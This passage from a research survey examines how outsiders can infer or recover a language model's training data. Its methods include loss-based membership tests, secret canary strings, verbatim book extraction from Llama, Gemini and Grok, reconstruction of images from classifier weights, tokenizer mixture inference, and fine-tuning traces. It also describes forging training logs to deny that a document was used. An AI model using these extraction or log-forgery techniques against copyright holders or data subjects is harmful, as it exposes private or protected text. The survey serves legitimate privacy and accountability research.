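where $D$ is the developer's training data and $x$ is her book. The probability is over the randomness of training, so estimating it directly means training models on $D$ without $x$. She doesn't know what is in $D$ or how the developer trained the model, and couldn't afford the training runs if she did.

Running the test on documents known to be absent from the training data measures the false positive rate for those documents, which can differ from the rate for a particular book. Suppose the test flags any document with a low loss. If half of all training runs without the book would still give it a low loss, while the comparison documents always have a high loss, the test's false positive rate would be zero on the comparison documents but 50% for the book.

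The comparison documents also have to resemble the book, which raises the problem with dates again. One proposal is to use only documents from just before and just after the developer's stated cutoff. But that date may be inaccurate, and the developer may have copied a website a year earlier, so none of that site's documents from just before the cutoff would be in the training data. This approach also doesn't help with a book published long before the cutoff.

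Zhang and colleagues' argument applies to an outsider who has only the finished model. Hayes and colleagues could measure their error rates because they trained models with and without each document. A developer with complete records and enough computing power could do the same, voluntarily or under a court order. But a developer willing to open its records could simply show the list of training data.

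### Pooling weak signals

An author with thousands of documents can ask whether the developer used them as a collection. This is called data-set inference, and it pools many small shifts, as Homer and colleagues' DNA test did. Suppose training lowers the loss on each document by a tenth of the normal variation between documents. A test on one document then has an AUC of only 0.53. If the author compares $n$ published documents with $n$ similar unpublished ones, the difference between the two averages, measured in standard errors, is

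$$z = 0.1\sqrt{n/2}$$

With 5,000 documents on each side, $z$ is 5. A difference that large would arise by chance about once in 3.5 million tries.

That calculation assumes that the published and unpublished documents differ only in whether the model trained on them. Maini and colleagues, whose method Zhang and colleagues examine, suggest using earlier drafts as the unpublished documents. But a final version is usually more polished than a draft. If polishing alone lowered the loss by a tenth of the normal variation, $z$ would also be 5 for a model that had trained on none of the documents, because pooling magnifies a bias as much as a real signal.

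Publishing a text also changes what other people write, so an unpublished version is not a fair comparison, even if the published one was chosen at random. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name this way, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained on Wikipedia and fan pages, and on none of the books, would still predict the Harry Potter version better than the unpublished one. A fair comparison would require replacing the name everywhere on the web and training the model again. For the same reason, a chatbot's ability to summarize a book, which some authors have cited in a lawsuit against OpenAI, is weak evidence that the book itself was in the training data.

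### Secret marks

The novelist can avoid these problems if she prepares before publication. Suppose her publisher writes down 1,000 random strings of characters, draws one by lot, hides it in the web page that carries her story and keeps the other 999 private. Later the publisher measures a suspect model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them. If the developer didn't use the page, the model has no connection with the draw. Some string will have the lowest loss, but the chance that it is the one the publisher drew is 1 in 1,000. More generally, with $N$ possible marks and an accusation whenever the planted one is among the $k$ lowest losses,

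$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{N}$$

so accepting any of the top ten places would raise the rate to 1%. Nobody has to train another model, because the probability comes from the draw and not from the training run. It holds even for a model that behaves strangely on some of the strings.

One in 1,000 is the chance that a mark the developer didn't use would come first, not the probability that the developer is innocent. Suppose the odds of use were even before the test, and a mark that the developer did use would come first half the time. A first place then raises the odds of use to 0.5/0.001, or 500 to 1. But if 1,000 publishers each test a model that used none of their pages, on average one will see its mark come first. A second, independently drawn mark would help, since both would come first by chance only once in a million.

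The publisher must be able to prove which string it drew, for instance by depositing a sealed record before publication. The mark must also be meaningless enough that nobody quotes it elsewhere. Failing to find the mark proves little, because the developer's software may have stripped out hidden text, and a short string that appears once may leave no measurable trace, given how weak the signal from ordinary documents is. The publisher needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't reveal. The method can't help with a book that is already on the web without a mark.

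Zhang and colleagues also accept watermarks, which spread the mark through the wording. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the writer's software slightly favours green ones. A model trained on enough of this text also tends to favour them. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected this preference when 5% of the training text was watermarked. In the first stage of Olmo 3's training, 5% would be about 295 billion tokens, so a single author could expect to reach that share only in a much smaller data set, such as one for fine-tuning.

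### Text that survives word for word

The best evidence that an unmarked book was used is that the model can continue a passage from it word for word. For a long passage that the prompt doesn't give away, Zhang and colleagues estimate the chance of a false accusation as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. If each of 50 tokens had two plausible options, there would be $2^{50}$ continuations, about a million billion, so even after 1,000 prompts the chance of a match by luck would be less than one in a trillion. Real continuations aren't all equally likely, and a passage of counting or legal boilerplate has far fewer alternatives, so this evidence needs distinctive text.

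Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens, and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50:

$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} P(\text{token}_t \mid \text{all earlier tokens in the passage})$$

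They counted a passage as memorized if $p$ was at least 0.1%. This threshold is strict, because it requires an average probability of about 87% per token. To check for false positives, they ran the same procedure on books published after the models were trained. In one 2025 novel, every passage except the copyright notice and popular quotations fell short of the threshold by a factor of at least a trillion.

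Most models had memorized very little of most books, but some had memorized very large parts of certain books. The table shows how much of each of two books lies in passages that a model would complete word for word at least 1% of the time. All three models had been trained on both books.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 90.9% | 0.4% |
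| Llama 1, 65 billion weights | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia, 12 billion weights | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Cooper and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 with only "Mr. and Mrs. D" and got a nearly exact copy of an entire Harry Potter book. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026) tested commercial chatbots in August and September 2025 and extracted 76.8% of the same book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 without having to bypass any safeguards.

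Memorized text is the clearest exception to the rule that mixing destroys detail. The rule holds on average, since Llama 3.1 had memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the collection that contained these books. But the loss is uneven, and Lemley and Cooper compare training to file compression that discards most detail but keeps some passages almost perfectly. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) found that they could extract more text from more popular books, probably because those books appear in the data many times. If so, adding up gradients would explain the pattern, since repeated copies keep pushing the weights in the same direction.

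Exact matching misses some of what a model has memorized. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives an example in which the exact continuation had a probability of zero, but versions within five small edits of it had a combined probability of 86%. Longer prompts can also reveal more. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

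A failed attempt to extract a book from a model is poor evidence that the book wasn't used. *Sandman Slim* was in Llama's training data, but when Cooper and Lemley gave the model the book's opening sentences, it wrote a different story. It did name the hero, James Stark, who wasn't in the prompt, but it could have learned the name from a review. Hayes and colleagues couldn't extract any of the 713 training examples that their test had correctly identified. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

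### How a developer might answer

A developer accused based on a loss test can challenge the test. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that such tests often also flag items that closely resemble training data but were not part of it. The developer's lawyers could run the same test on similar documents that were never in the training data and show the judge how many it flags.

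A more aggressive reply is to produce a training log that leaves the document out, using the forging method described earlier. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) calls this a proof of repudiation. The forged log leads to nearly the same model, so a membership test gives the same result whether the log is true or false. Kong and colleagues produced logs that passed their checks for at least 98.8% of the images in a set of handwritten digits and 87.8% in a set of small photographs.

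A stricter check may reveal that those logs are forged. Kong and colleagues replaced whole batches, the kind of forgery that Suliman and colleagues found easy to detect in small models. Replacing batches also failed for unusual items, because no combination of ordinary examples has the same effect on the weights. A random secret mark is unusual by design, so its use in training should be among the hardest to deny with a forged log.

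The developer's best reply to word-for-word evidence is that the model learned the text from another source, and sometimes that is true. Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, which wasn't trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It completed a few passages, which were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Near-duplicates of a document can have the same effect, as in Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues' retraining experiment. This explanation becomes less plausible as the extracted text gets longer and more obscure. The developer could still say that a whole novel came from a pirated copy on a website, but that would concede that the novel was in the training data.

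## Can the training data be rebuilt from the weights alone?

People can extract a book from a language model because the model produces text. An image classifier produces only scores for its categories, so nobody can prompt it to repeat a training image. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022), Haim, Yehudai and colleagues still rebuilt dozens of training images from the weights of small classifiers, without any list of candidate images. Their method relies on an equation that the weights of certain networks satisfy after very long training.

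### An equation for the training points

A network that sorts inputs into two classes, labelled +1 and −1, can do so with a single output $\Phi$ that is positive for the first class and negative for the second. The inputs where $\Phi$ is zero form the decision boundary. The usual loss for an example with label $y$ is $\log(1 + e^{-y\Phi})$. Training can continue after the network has classified every example correctly, because larger outputs still lower this loss. But each example's effect on the weights then shrinks roughly in proportion to $e^{-y\Phi}$. An example with an output of 5 has about 150 times the effect of one with an output of 10. Once training has doubled both outputs, it has about 22,000 times the effect. Eventually only the examples with outputs nearest to zero still change the weights noticeably, and their accumulated gradients outweigh the random starting weights.

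Theorems by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky make this precise. In the limit, and apart from their overall scale, the weights satisfy

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i \, y_i \, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

where $x_i$ is a training example and $\lambda_i$ is its multiplier. The multiplier is zero unless the example is on the margin, which means that no other training example has an output closer to zero. The theorems assume extremely small training steps and a network whose outputs grow by a fixed power when all its weights grow together.

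In a toy classifier that outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is simply the input. Suppose the training points are (1, 2) and (1, −1) with label +1, and (−3, 1) with label −1. The weights settle in the direction (1, 0), and

$$(1, 0) = \tfrac{1}{3}(1, 2) + \tfrac{2}{3}(1, -1)$$

Both of these points have an output of 1. The third has an output of −3, so it is not on the margin and does not contribute to the final direction.

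### Searching for the images

The investigator knows $\theta$ but not the examples or the multipliers. Haim and colleagues start with random noise in place of images, using at least twice as many candidates as there could be training examples, and give half of them each label. They then adjust every pixel and multiplier to make

$$\Big\lVert \theta - \sum_i \lambda_i \, y_i \, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i) \Big\rVert^2$$

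as small as possible, with penalties for negative multipliers and for pixel values outside the valid range.

One of their networks was trained to separate animals from vehicles, with a million passes over 500 small colour photographs. It had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and about 4 million weights in total. Another was trained to separate odd from even digits using 500 handwritten examples. The best reconstructions from both networks were slightly noisy but clearly matched individual training images.

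The best reconstructions were chosen from 100,000 candidates, 1,000 from each of 100 runs, by comparing them with the real training images. Someone without those images would need another way to tell the good reconstructions from the rest.

Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks*, extended the method to several classes. They replaced the single output with the right class's lead over its closest rival:

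$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i \, \nabla_\theta \Big[ \Phi_{y_i}(\theta; x_i) - \max_{j \ne y_i} \Phi_j(\theta; x_i) \Big]$$

A network trained on 500 photographs gave many more good reconstructions with ten classes than with two. Buzaglo and colleagues suggest that more classes put more examples on the margin. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, also put more examples there and made them easier to recover. With weight decay, reconstruction no longer required the unusually small starting weights that Haim and colleagues had used.

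Recovery gets harder as the training set grows. Buzaglo and colleagues also tested a network of about 130 million weights trained on 5,000 photographs in 100 classes. Most of the photographs were on or near the margin, but only a few dozen reconstructions were good. *ImpMIA* (2025) notes that attacks of this type had still not gone beyond a few thousand examples and mostly worked on simple networks.

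### Merging and splitting

Haim and colleagues had some reason to expect a unique solution. Each of the 4 million weights supplies an equation, while 1,000 candidate photographs with 3,072 values each contain only about 3 million unknowns. But they had no proof, and *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) showed that these equations can have infinitely many solutions.

Their constructions use a property of ReLU units, which output zero below a threshold and increase linearly above it. If an input $x$ moves without switching any unit on or off, the gradient changes linearly with it, as $Ax + c$. A weighted sum of such gradients depends only on the total of the multipliers and the weighted average of the inputs.

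Two points with the same label and the same active units can therefore merge into one:

$$x' = \frac{\lambda_1 x_1 + \lambda_2 x_2}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2}, \qquad \lambda' = \lambda_1 + \lambda_2$$

In the toy classifier, the points (1, 2) and (1, −1) merge into (1, 0), with a multiplier of 1. If the points were photographs, the merged point would be a blend of the two pictures.

A point can also split in two by moving in opposite directions along some line $\nu$:

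$$x \;\rightarrow\; x + \alpha\nu \ \text{ with multiplier } \tfrac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}\lambda, \qquad x - \beta\nu \ \text{ with multiplier } \tfrac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}\lambda$$

The point (1, 0) can split back into (1, 2) and (1, −1). It can also split into (1, 1000) and (1, −1000), each with a multiplier of one half. Those two points both have an output of 1, so even an investigator who knew the margin couldn't rule them out.

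In a network with many units, moving a point that far would usually switch some units on or off, which breaks the construction. The construction can still work if the training data don't span the input space, because some direction is then perpendicular to every training point. In a two-layer network, the equation makes each first-layer unit's input weights a weighted sum of training points, so moving a point in that direction doesn't affect any unit. Refael and colleagues prove that in this case, for any distance $r$, some data set satisfies the equation exactly and lies entirely on the margin, even though each of its points is more than $r$ away from every real training point.

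This span condition always holds when there are fewer examples than input values. For instance, 500 photographs can span at most 500 of 3,072 dimensions. In the remaining directions, the equations require only that the candidates' movements cancel out, so two candidates can move apart indefinitely. This is why the count of equations was misleading. The theorem covers two-layer networks and Haim and colleagues' networks had three layers, but the argument about the first layer is the same.

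If the data almost fit into a smaller space, points can still split, but only up to a limit. Refael and colleagues can guarantee a distance inversely proportional to the data's width in the thinnest direction.

Haim and colleagues had also tested a case where the data do span the space, using 20 points around a circle with alternating labels. They recovered all 20 with small errors and no prior knowledge. A search for the inputs with the most extreme outputs found only seven. The theorem about unlimited distances doesn't apply to the circle, which may partly explain why their reconstruction succeeded.

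### What the prior knowledge was doing

Haim and colleagues used prior knowledge about the photographs. They started their candidates at a suitable scale and penalized impossible pixel values, which would exclude most distant solutions. To measure how much this knowledge matters, Refael and colleagues trained a two-layer network on 500 random points, all at distance 1 from the centre of a 784-dimensional space. They then ran the search without penalties on the candidates, starting them at various distances from the centre.

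Every run fitted the weights about equally well, with final scores between 330 and 332. But the further the starting distance was from 1, the further the reconstructions were from the real points. An investigator who didn't know the right distance couldn't have used the scores to choose the best run. (A perfect fit would score zero, so these weren't the exact alternative solutions from the theorem.)

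For photographs, adding a constant to every pixel value in the training set weakened the prior knowledge. This required no retraining, because adjusting the first layer's biases in Haim and colleagues' network has the same effect. With a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions showed only vague features of a few training photographs, and with a shift of 5 the attack failed completely.

Refael and colleagues suggest that a secret shift could protect a model, but concede that an attacker might work it out from the weights. An attacker could also try many values for the shift if it is the same for every pixel, because it is then a single unknown number.

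Refael and colleagues conclude that longer training makes reconstruction less reliable, because their guaranteed splitting distance grows as the weights come closer to satisfying the equation. Haim and colleagues, however, found that longer training improved their reconstructions. Both could be right, since longer training makes the equation more accurate, which helps an attacker whose prior knowledge already rules out the distant solutions.

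### Guaranteed recovery in one dimension

If each input is a single number, no direction is perpendicular to the training points unless they are all zero. *Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Vardi and Safran, 2024) proves that an attacker can then recover some real training points. In the simplest case, the network has one unit and one training example. If it outputs $2\max(0,\, 1.2x + 1.6)$ and the margin is 5, the example must be 0.75, because no other input gives an output of 5.

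With more units, the graph of the output is a chain of straight pieces that meet at breakpoints, one for each unit. Under the equation, a breakpoint's position depends only on which training points activate its unit. So if two units switch on in the same direction at different places, a training point must lie between their breakpoints. Among any three neighbouring breakpoints, at least two belong to units that switch on in the same direction, so the two straight pieces between the three breakpoints must contain a training point on the margin. Each sloping piece reaches the positive and negative margin values at most once each, which leaves at most four candidates for that point.

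A piece that runs flat along the margin would have infinitely many candidates. To handle this case, Smorodinsky and colleagues also assume that some unit is active on every training point and that no small change to the weights would reduce their overall size while keeping the same margin. They then prove that one of two breakpoints is a training point.

At least a quarter of the entries in the resulting finite list are real training points, whatever the size of the network or the data set. The proof doesn't identify which entries are real, and the list may not include every training point. The attacker also has to know the margin. Knowing it rules out most splits, because moving a point along a sloping piece changes its output. If the weights satisfy the equation only approximately, each candidate becomes a short interval.

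In high dimensions, checking whether a candidate was a training example is easier than rebuilding one. *ImpMIA* takes a pool of candidate images and looks for those that best satisfy the equation. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove that if the examples are nearly perpendicular to each other, as random points in many dimensions tend to be, every training example is on the margin and new examples have outputs much closer to zero. In an experiment with 20 training points and only 100 dimensions, far fewer than their theorem requires, nearly all new points fell short of the margin.

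### The choice of units and optimizer

Merging works because ReLU units are piecewise linear, so other units can give different results. *Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses two-layer networks whose units raise their input to a power. When the power is 1, the weights determine only the sum $\sum_i \lambda_i y_i x_i$, so information is lost much as it is in the regression example. When the power is 2, they determine only a table of sums of products of pairs of input values. When it is 3 or more, they almost always determine every example on the margin, if the examples are linearly independent and have length 1.

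The network must also be wide enough. For cubes and inputs with $d$ values, the proof needs at least $d(d+1)/2$ units, or about 4.7 million for one of the small colour photographs. Knowing the examples' length is also prior knowledge.

The optimizer matters too, because Haim and colleagues' equation describes plain gradient descent. *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum, 2026) derives the corresponding conditions for Adam, a close relative of AdamW, and for Muon, a newer optimizer. In the setting analysed for Adam, the known side of the equation contains only the positions and signs of the weights tied for the largest size. At typical solutions, this gives no more equations than examples on the margin, so 500 photographs would give at most 500 equations for about 1.5 million pixel values.

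In their main experiments with 500 images, Habani and colleagues got the best reconstructions from networks trained with Muon. Reconstructions were coarser with plain gradient descent and largely unrecognizable with Adam. Muon's advantage depended on the network and the amount of data, while Adam was consistently the hardest to attack. But they don't prove that Adam protects privacy, and a different attack might do better.

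### Reconstruction from Bayesian models

A Bayesian model gives a probability distribution over possible weights, called the posterior, instead of a single set of weights. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (Wynne, 2025) shows that the spread of this distribution provides extra information about the training data.

Suppose someone estimates an average from the numbers 2, 4 and 9. An ordinary estimate is 5, which says nothing about how many numbers there were. In Wynne's Bayesian version, with $N$ numbers, the posterior has

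$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{N+1}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{N+1}$$

Here the mean is 3.75 and the variance is 0.25. We can work out from the variance that there were three numbers, and from the mean that they added up to 15. But 5, 5 and 5 would give the same posterior, so we can't recover the individual numbers.

Wynne proves a general version of this. An attacker looks for made-up data that would lead to the same posterior as the real data. The mismatch between the two posteriors equals a distance between the two data sets' summed per-example gradients, compared across all the plausible weights. Matching the posterior therefore recovers exactly the features of the data that affect those gradients. A model that uses more features exposes more of its data. Wynne argues that a reconstruction may therefore fail because of the model rather than a weak attack.

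Wynne tested the attack on a published model that predicts 434 young children's test scores from their mothers' IQ scores. Using 1,000 samples from the model's posterior, the attack recovered the number of children and the mean and variance of both sets of scores. It could not recover any one child's score.

### Selecting text with a similar effect

These methods don't transfer easily to language models. Pretraining normally stops long before the weights could satisfy an equation like Haim and colleagues', and a search can't change a word slightly the way it can change a pixel. Pretraining data is also much too large for the weights to store. Recovering fine-tuning data is more promising, because the data often takes up less space than the weights and the weights from before fine-tuning are often public.

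The starting weights can help a great deal. For networks that behave almost linearly during training, *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) describes a related equation that involves gradients at all the data points, not only those on the margin. According to Shen and colleagues, earlier work proved that an attacker with the starting weights can recover such a network's whole training set.

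Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, use the weights from before and after fine-tuning to choose matching texts from a public collection. Their method, SELECT, works in four steps:

1. Use the fine-tuned model to label each public text, for instance with a news topic.
2. Compute the change each text calls for in the model's last layer, both at the original weights and at points on a straight line between the old and new weights.
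3. Shrink each of these changes to 4,096 numbers by random projection.
4. Add texts one at a time, so that their combined change points from the old weights towards the new ones.

The last step uses the sum of the texts' changes because the best individual matches are often near-duplicates. Suppose fine-tuning moved two weights in the direction (1, 1), and three texts would change them by (2.2, 1), (2.1, 1) and (1, 2). The first two texts match best individually, but their sum is (4.3, 2), which is far from the right direction. The first and third add up to (3.2, 3), which is almost exactly in the right direction.

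Morris and colleagues tested each selection by fine-tuning a new model on it. They did this for three classification tasks and for web text from the MSMARCO collection. For web text, they measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 2 is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely options for each token. Each selection contained 1,000 texts, while the real fine-tuning sets had 10,000 examples.

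| Model and task | Random texts | SELECT | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news topics (AG News), accuracy | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics (DBPedia), accuracy | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| GPT-2, film reviews (IMDB), accuracy | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights, MSMARCO, perplexity | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights, MSMARCO, perplexity | 4.15 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

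The weight change contains useful information about which texts to train on. But for the smaller Llama model, simply choosing the texts with the lowest perplexity did almost as well, at 2.63. Morris and colleagues also used a validation set, which a real investigator might not have, to pick the best version of each new model.

In these tests, SELECT could choose texts that weren't in the fine-tuning set at all and still produce a useful model, so a good score doesn't mean it found the original data. For the larger Llama model, the selected texts were hardly any closer in meaning to the real data than random ones, with a distance of 1.329 against 1.331. Morris and colleagues explain that the public texts already resembled the real data. On AG News the distance fell from 1.11 to 1.07, but in a separate check, replacing the selected texts with real training examples lowered it to 0.685. SELECT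 finds texts whose combined effect on the weights is similar to that of the real data, and many collections can have that effect, just as many sets of images can satisfy Haim and colleagues' equation.

If the real examples are in the public collection, SELECT may find some of them. Morris and colleagues mixed real fine-tuning data into the collection and found that the selected texts came closer to the original data as the real share rose from about 10% to 90%. Some of that improvement would happen with random selection too, since a random sample from a collection that is 90% real is also about 90% real.

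Investigators can sometimes recover exact content from a model fine-tuned on a narrow subject. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) describes a method that compares the token probabilities of the fine-tuned and original models, without using the weights. The method gives the fine-tuned model a vague opening and exaggerates the difference in probabilities at every step, so the generated text drifts towards whatever fine-tuning made more likely. This recovered facts that researchers had planted in the fine-tuning data. It also revealed a fictional character whom nobody had meant to include, because the language model that wrote the training documents had repeatedly invented the same person.

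In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) try to describe what a model learned from fine-tuning instead of recovering the original text. They create many fine-tuned models with known changes and use them to train an add-on that makes a model describe how fine-tuning changed it. In their tests, models with the add-on could report hidden behaviours and summarize newly learned facts. Such a summary can be accurate without identifying a single training document, and so can an estimate of how much of the data was, say, code or English.

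## Which broad facts about training can still be read from a model?

An investigator who can't recover any single document may still be able to find out how much of the data was code, what subject a model was fine-tuned on, or which earlier model it came from. Such broad facts can take few bits to specify. The proportions of five kinds of text, measured to the nearest percentage point, have about 4.6 million possible combinations, so specifying one takes about 22 bits, compared with 704 bits for each random string in Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues' memory experiments. Every training example also affects the proportions, while a document's exact wording appears only in that document and its copies.

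### Proportions from a tokenizer

The best evidence about proportions comes from the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, rather than from the weights. Every language model has a tokenizer, and developers build it from a sample of text before they train the model. Nearly all of them use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes (roughly, characters), merges the pair of neighbours that occurs most often into a new token, and repeats. The result is an ordered list of merges. Companies often publish this list even when they keep the weights secret, so that customers can work out what a query will cost.

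Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, showed how to get proportions from such a list. At step $t$, the merged pair $m$ must have been at least as common as every other pair $p$. Let $\alpha_i$ be the unknown share of category $i$, and let $c_{i,p}^{(t)}$ be how often pair $p$ occurs in sample text from that category after the earlier merges. Then

$$\sum_i \alpha_i \, c_{i,m}^{(t)} \ge \sum_i \alpha_i \, c_{i,p}^{(t)} \quad \text{for all } p \ne m$$

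For example, suppose the data contained only English and code, and three pairs occur this often per 1,000 pairs:

| Pair | English | Code |
|---|---|---|
| "t" and "h" | 30 | 10 |
| Semicolon and new line | 0 | 50 |
| "i" and "n" | 25 | 10 |

Let $a$ be the share of English. If the first merge was "t" and "h", then $30a + 10(1-a)$ is at least $50(1-a)$, so $a$ is at least 57%. If the second merge was the semicolon and new line, then $50(1-a)$ is at least $25a + 10(1-a)$, so $a$ is at most 62%. These two merges narrow $a$ to a range of five percentage points, and real merge lists have tens of thousands of entries. The investigator's samples only approximate the original data, so some of the inequalities conflict. Hayase and colleagues use linear programming to find the shares that violate the inequalities least.

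A merge list keeps this information because each new merge adds a line without changing the earlier ones, whereas a training step changes numbers that earlier steps had already changed.

Hayase and colleagues tested the method on tokenizers they had built from known mixtures. For five languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points, compared with 20 for a random guess. For five sources such as books, Wikipedia and academic papers, it was about 1.3 points, because these sources share much of their vocabulary. The investigator's samples must also resemble the original data. When the researchers built the tokenizers from web text in ten languages but took the samples from Wikipedia, the error rose about a hundredfold, to 1.7 points.

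Hayase and colleagues estimated that code made up 63% of the data used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer. They estimated that non-English text made up 3% of the data for GPT-3.5's tokenizer and 39% for GPT-4o's. A tokenizer's training data may differ from the model's, however. For the first Llama model, they estimated that books made up 23% of the tokenizer's data, while books reportedly made up 4.5% of the model's. Developers also reuse tokenizers. Llama 3's merge list consists of the 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's tokenizer and 27,744 new ones, so most of it reflects OpenAI's data.

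### Proportions from weights

The direction in which fine-tuning moved a model's weights can give a rough estimate of the proportions of different kinds of document in the training data. Suppose a model has two weights, and each sports article moves them by (1, 0) and each business article by (0, 1). If fine-tuning moved the weights by (300, 100), three quarters of the articles were about sport. We don't know which articles they were, but we have only two unknowns to find instead of one for every candidate document. If both kinds of article moved the weights in the same direction, we couldn't recover even the proportions.

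In real models, the gradients of different categories overlap and change as training goes on. An investigator would like to measure them at checkpoints along the way, but developers rarely release those. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, replace the missing checkpoints with 15 blends of the original and fine-tuned weights:

$$\tilde\theta_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha_t\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

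Here $\alpha_t$ rises from near 0 to near 1. At each blend, they take sample texts from every category and measure how strongly each text would push the weights towards the fine-tuned model:

$$m = \frac{-g \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}, \qquad v = \theta_{\text{tuned}} - \tilde\theta_t$$

where $g$ is the text's gradient. They average these scores within each category and convert the averages into proportions. A fixed formula can do the conversion, or the investigator can train a small neural network to do it. Training that network requires fine-tuning more copies of the original model on mixtures the investigator has chosen.

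Huang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 on 40 known mixtures from each of four text collections. Each collection had three to ten categories, such as news topics or review ratings. The table gives the average error per category, in percentage points, for the best version of each method.

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming equal shares | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Membership test on each sample text | 6.3 | 14.1 |
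| WARP with a fixed formula | 8.6 | 12.7 |
| WARP with a trained network | 4.6 | 10.4 |

An error of 4.6 points is small enough to tell a dominant category from a minor one. For GPT-2, even the trained version was only about a third better than assuming equal shares. On BERT, testing the sample texts one at a time and counting the results worked better than WARP's fixed formula, so WARP's lead there depends on the trained network. The blends worked better than real checkpoints, which gave an error of 7.4 points for BERT with the trained network. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to noisier real training runs.

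WARP assumes that the investigator has the original model, knows all the categories, and can draw labelled samples from the same source as the fine-tuning data. These are strong assumptions for a commercial chatbot, which goes through several stages of training on dozens of kinds of data. Huang and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### The subject of fine-tuning

An investigator who doesn't know the categories can sometimes still identify the subject of a model's fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token. They ran 10,000 texts through a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. The average differences contained clues about the fine-tuning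 data's subject, even though the texts were unrelated to that data.

They used two methods to interpret the difference. One finds the tokens that correspond to it most closely. The other adds a scaled copy of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it writes, which makes the output resemble the fine-tuning data. For example, one model had learned false facts about baking cakes. With the difference added, it responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with a method for baking a cake.

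Minder and colleagues then asked GPT-5 to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. The models had 1 billion to 32 billion weights, and their training data included false facts, bad medical advice and a word-guessing game. With the clues and up to five prompts to try on the models, GPT-5 identified the general subject for 91% of them. Without the clues, it identified the subject for 39%, even with 50 prompts. It was much worse at details, and its descriptions scored at least 4 out of 5 for only 30% of the models with the clues and 1% without them.

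One of the 33 models came from Cloud and colleagues' work on subliminal learning and had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. GPT-5 worked out from the clues alone that cats were involved.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a kind of overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by making text about cakes more likely whatever the prompt. They checked this by undoing the change in activations along the direction they had found. All three models they tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

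If this explanation is right, more varied training data should weaken the trace, and in tests it did. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened it substantially. With equal numbers of each, GPT-5's average grade was never above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the subject without any of the details. The mixing also made some models learn the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace. The method is therefore most useful for a model fine-tuned on one narrow subject.

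### When a model learned something

Mixing is less effective at removing traces of when a model learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model with a billion weights on facts about 16,000 famous people, using invented names so that earlier training couldn't help. They split the people into six groups and trained on one group after another. Then they asked the model about each name with a question that had not appeared in training, and averaged the activations for each group. When they plotted the six averages in two suitably chosen dimensions, the points lay along a line in the order of training.

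They also trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations whether a name came from the first group or the last. It was right more than 90% of the time on names not used to train it. They then trained the Llama model for 30 more passes through all six groups shuffled together. Nothing in this extra training rewarded keeping the groups distinct, but a new classifier was still right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

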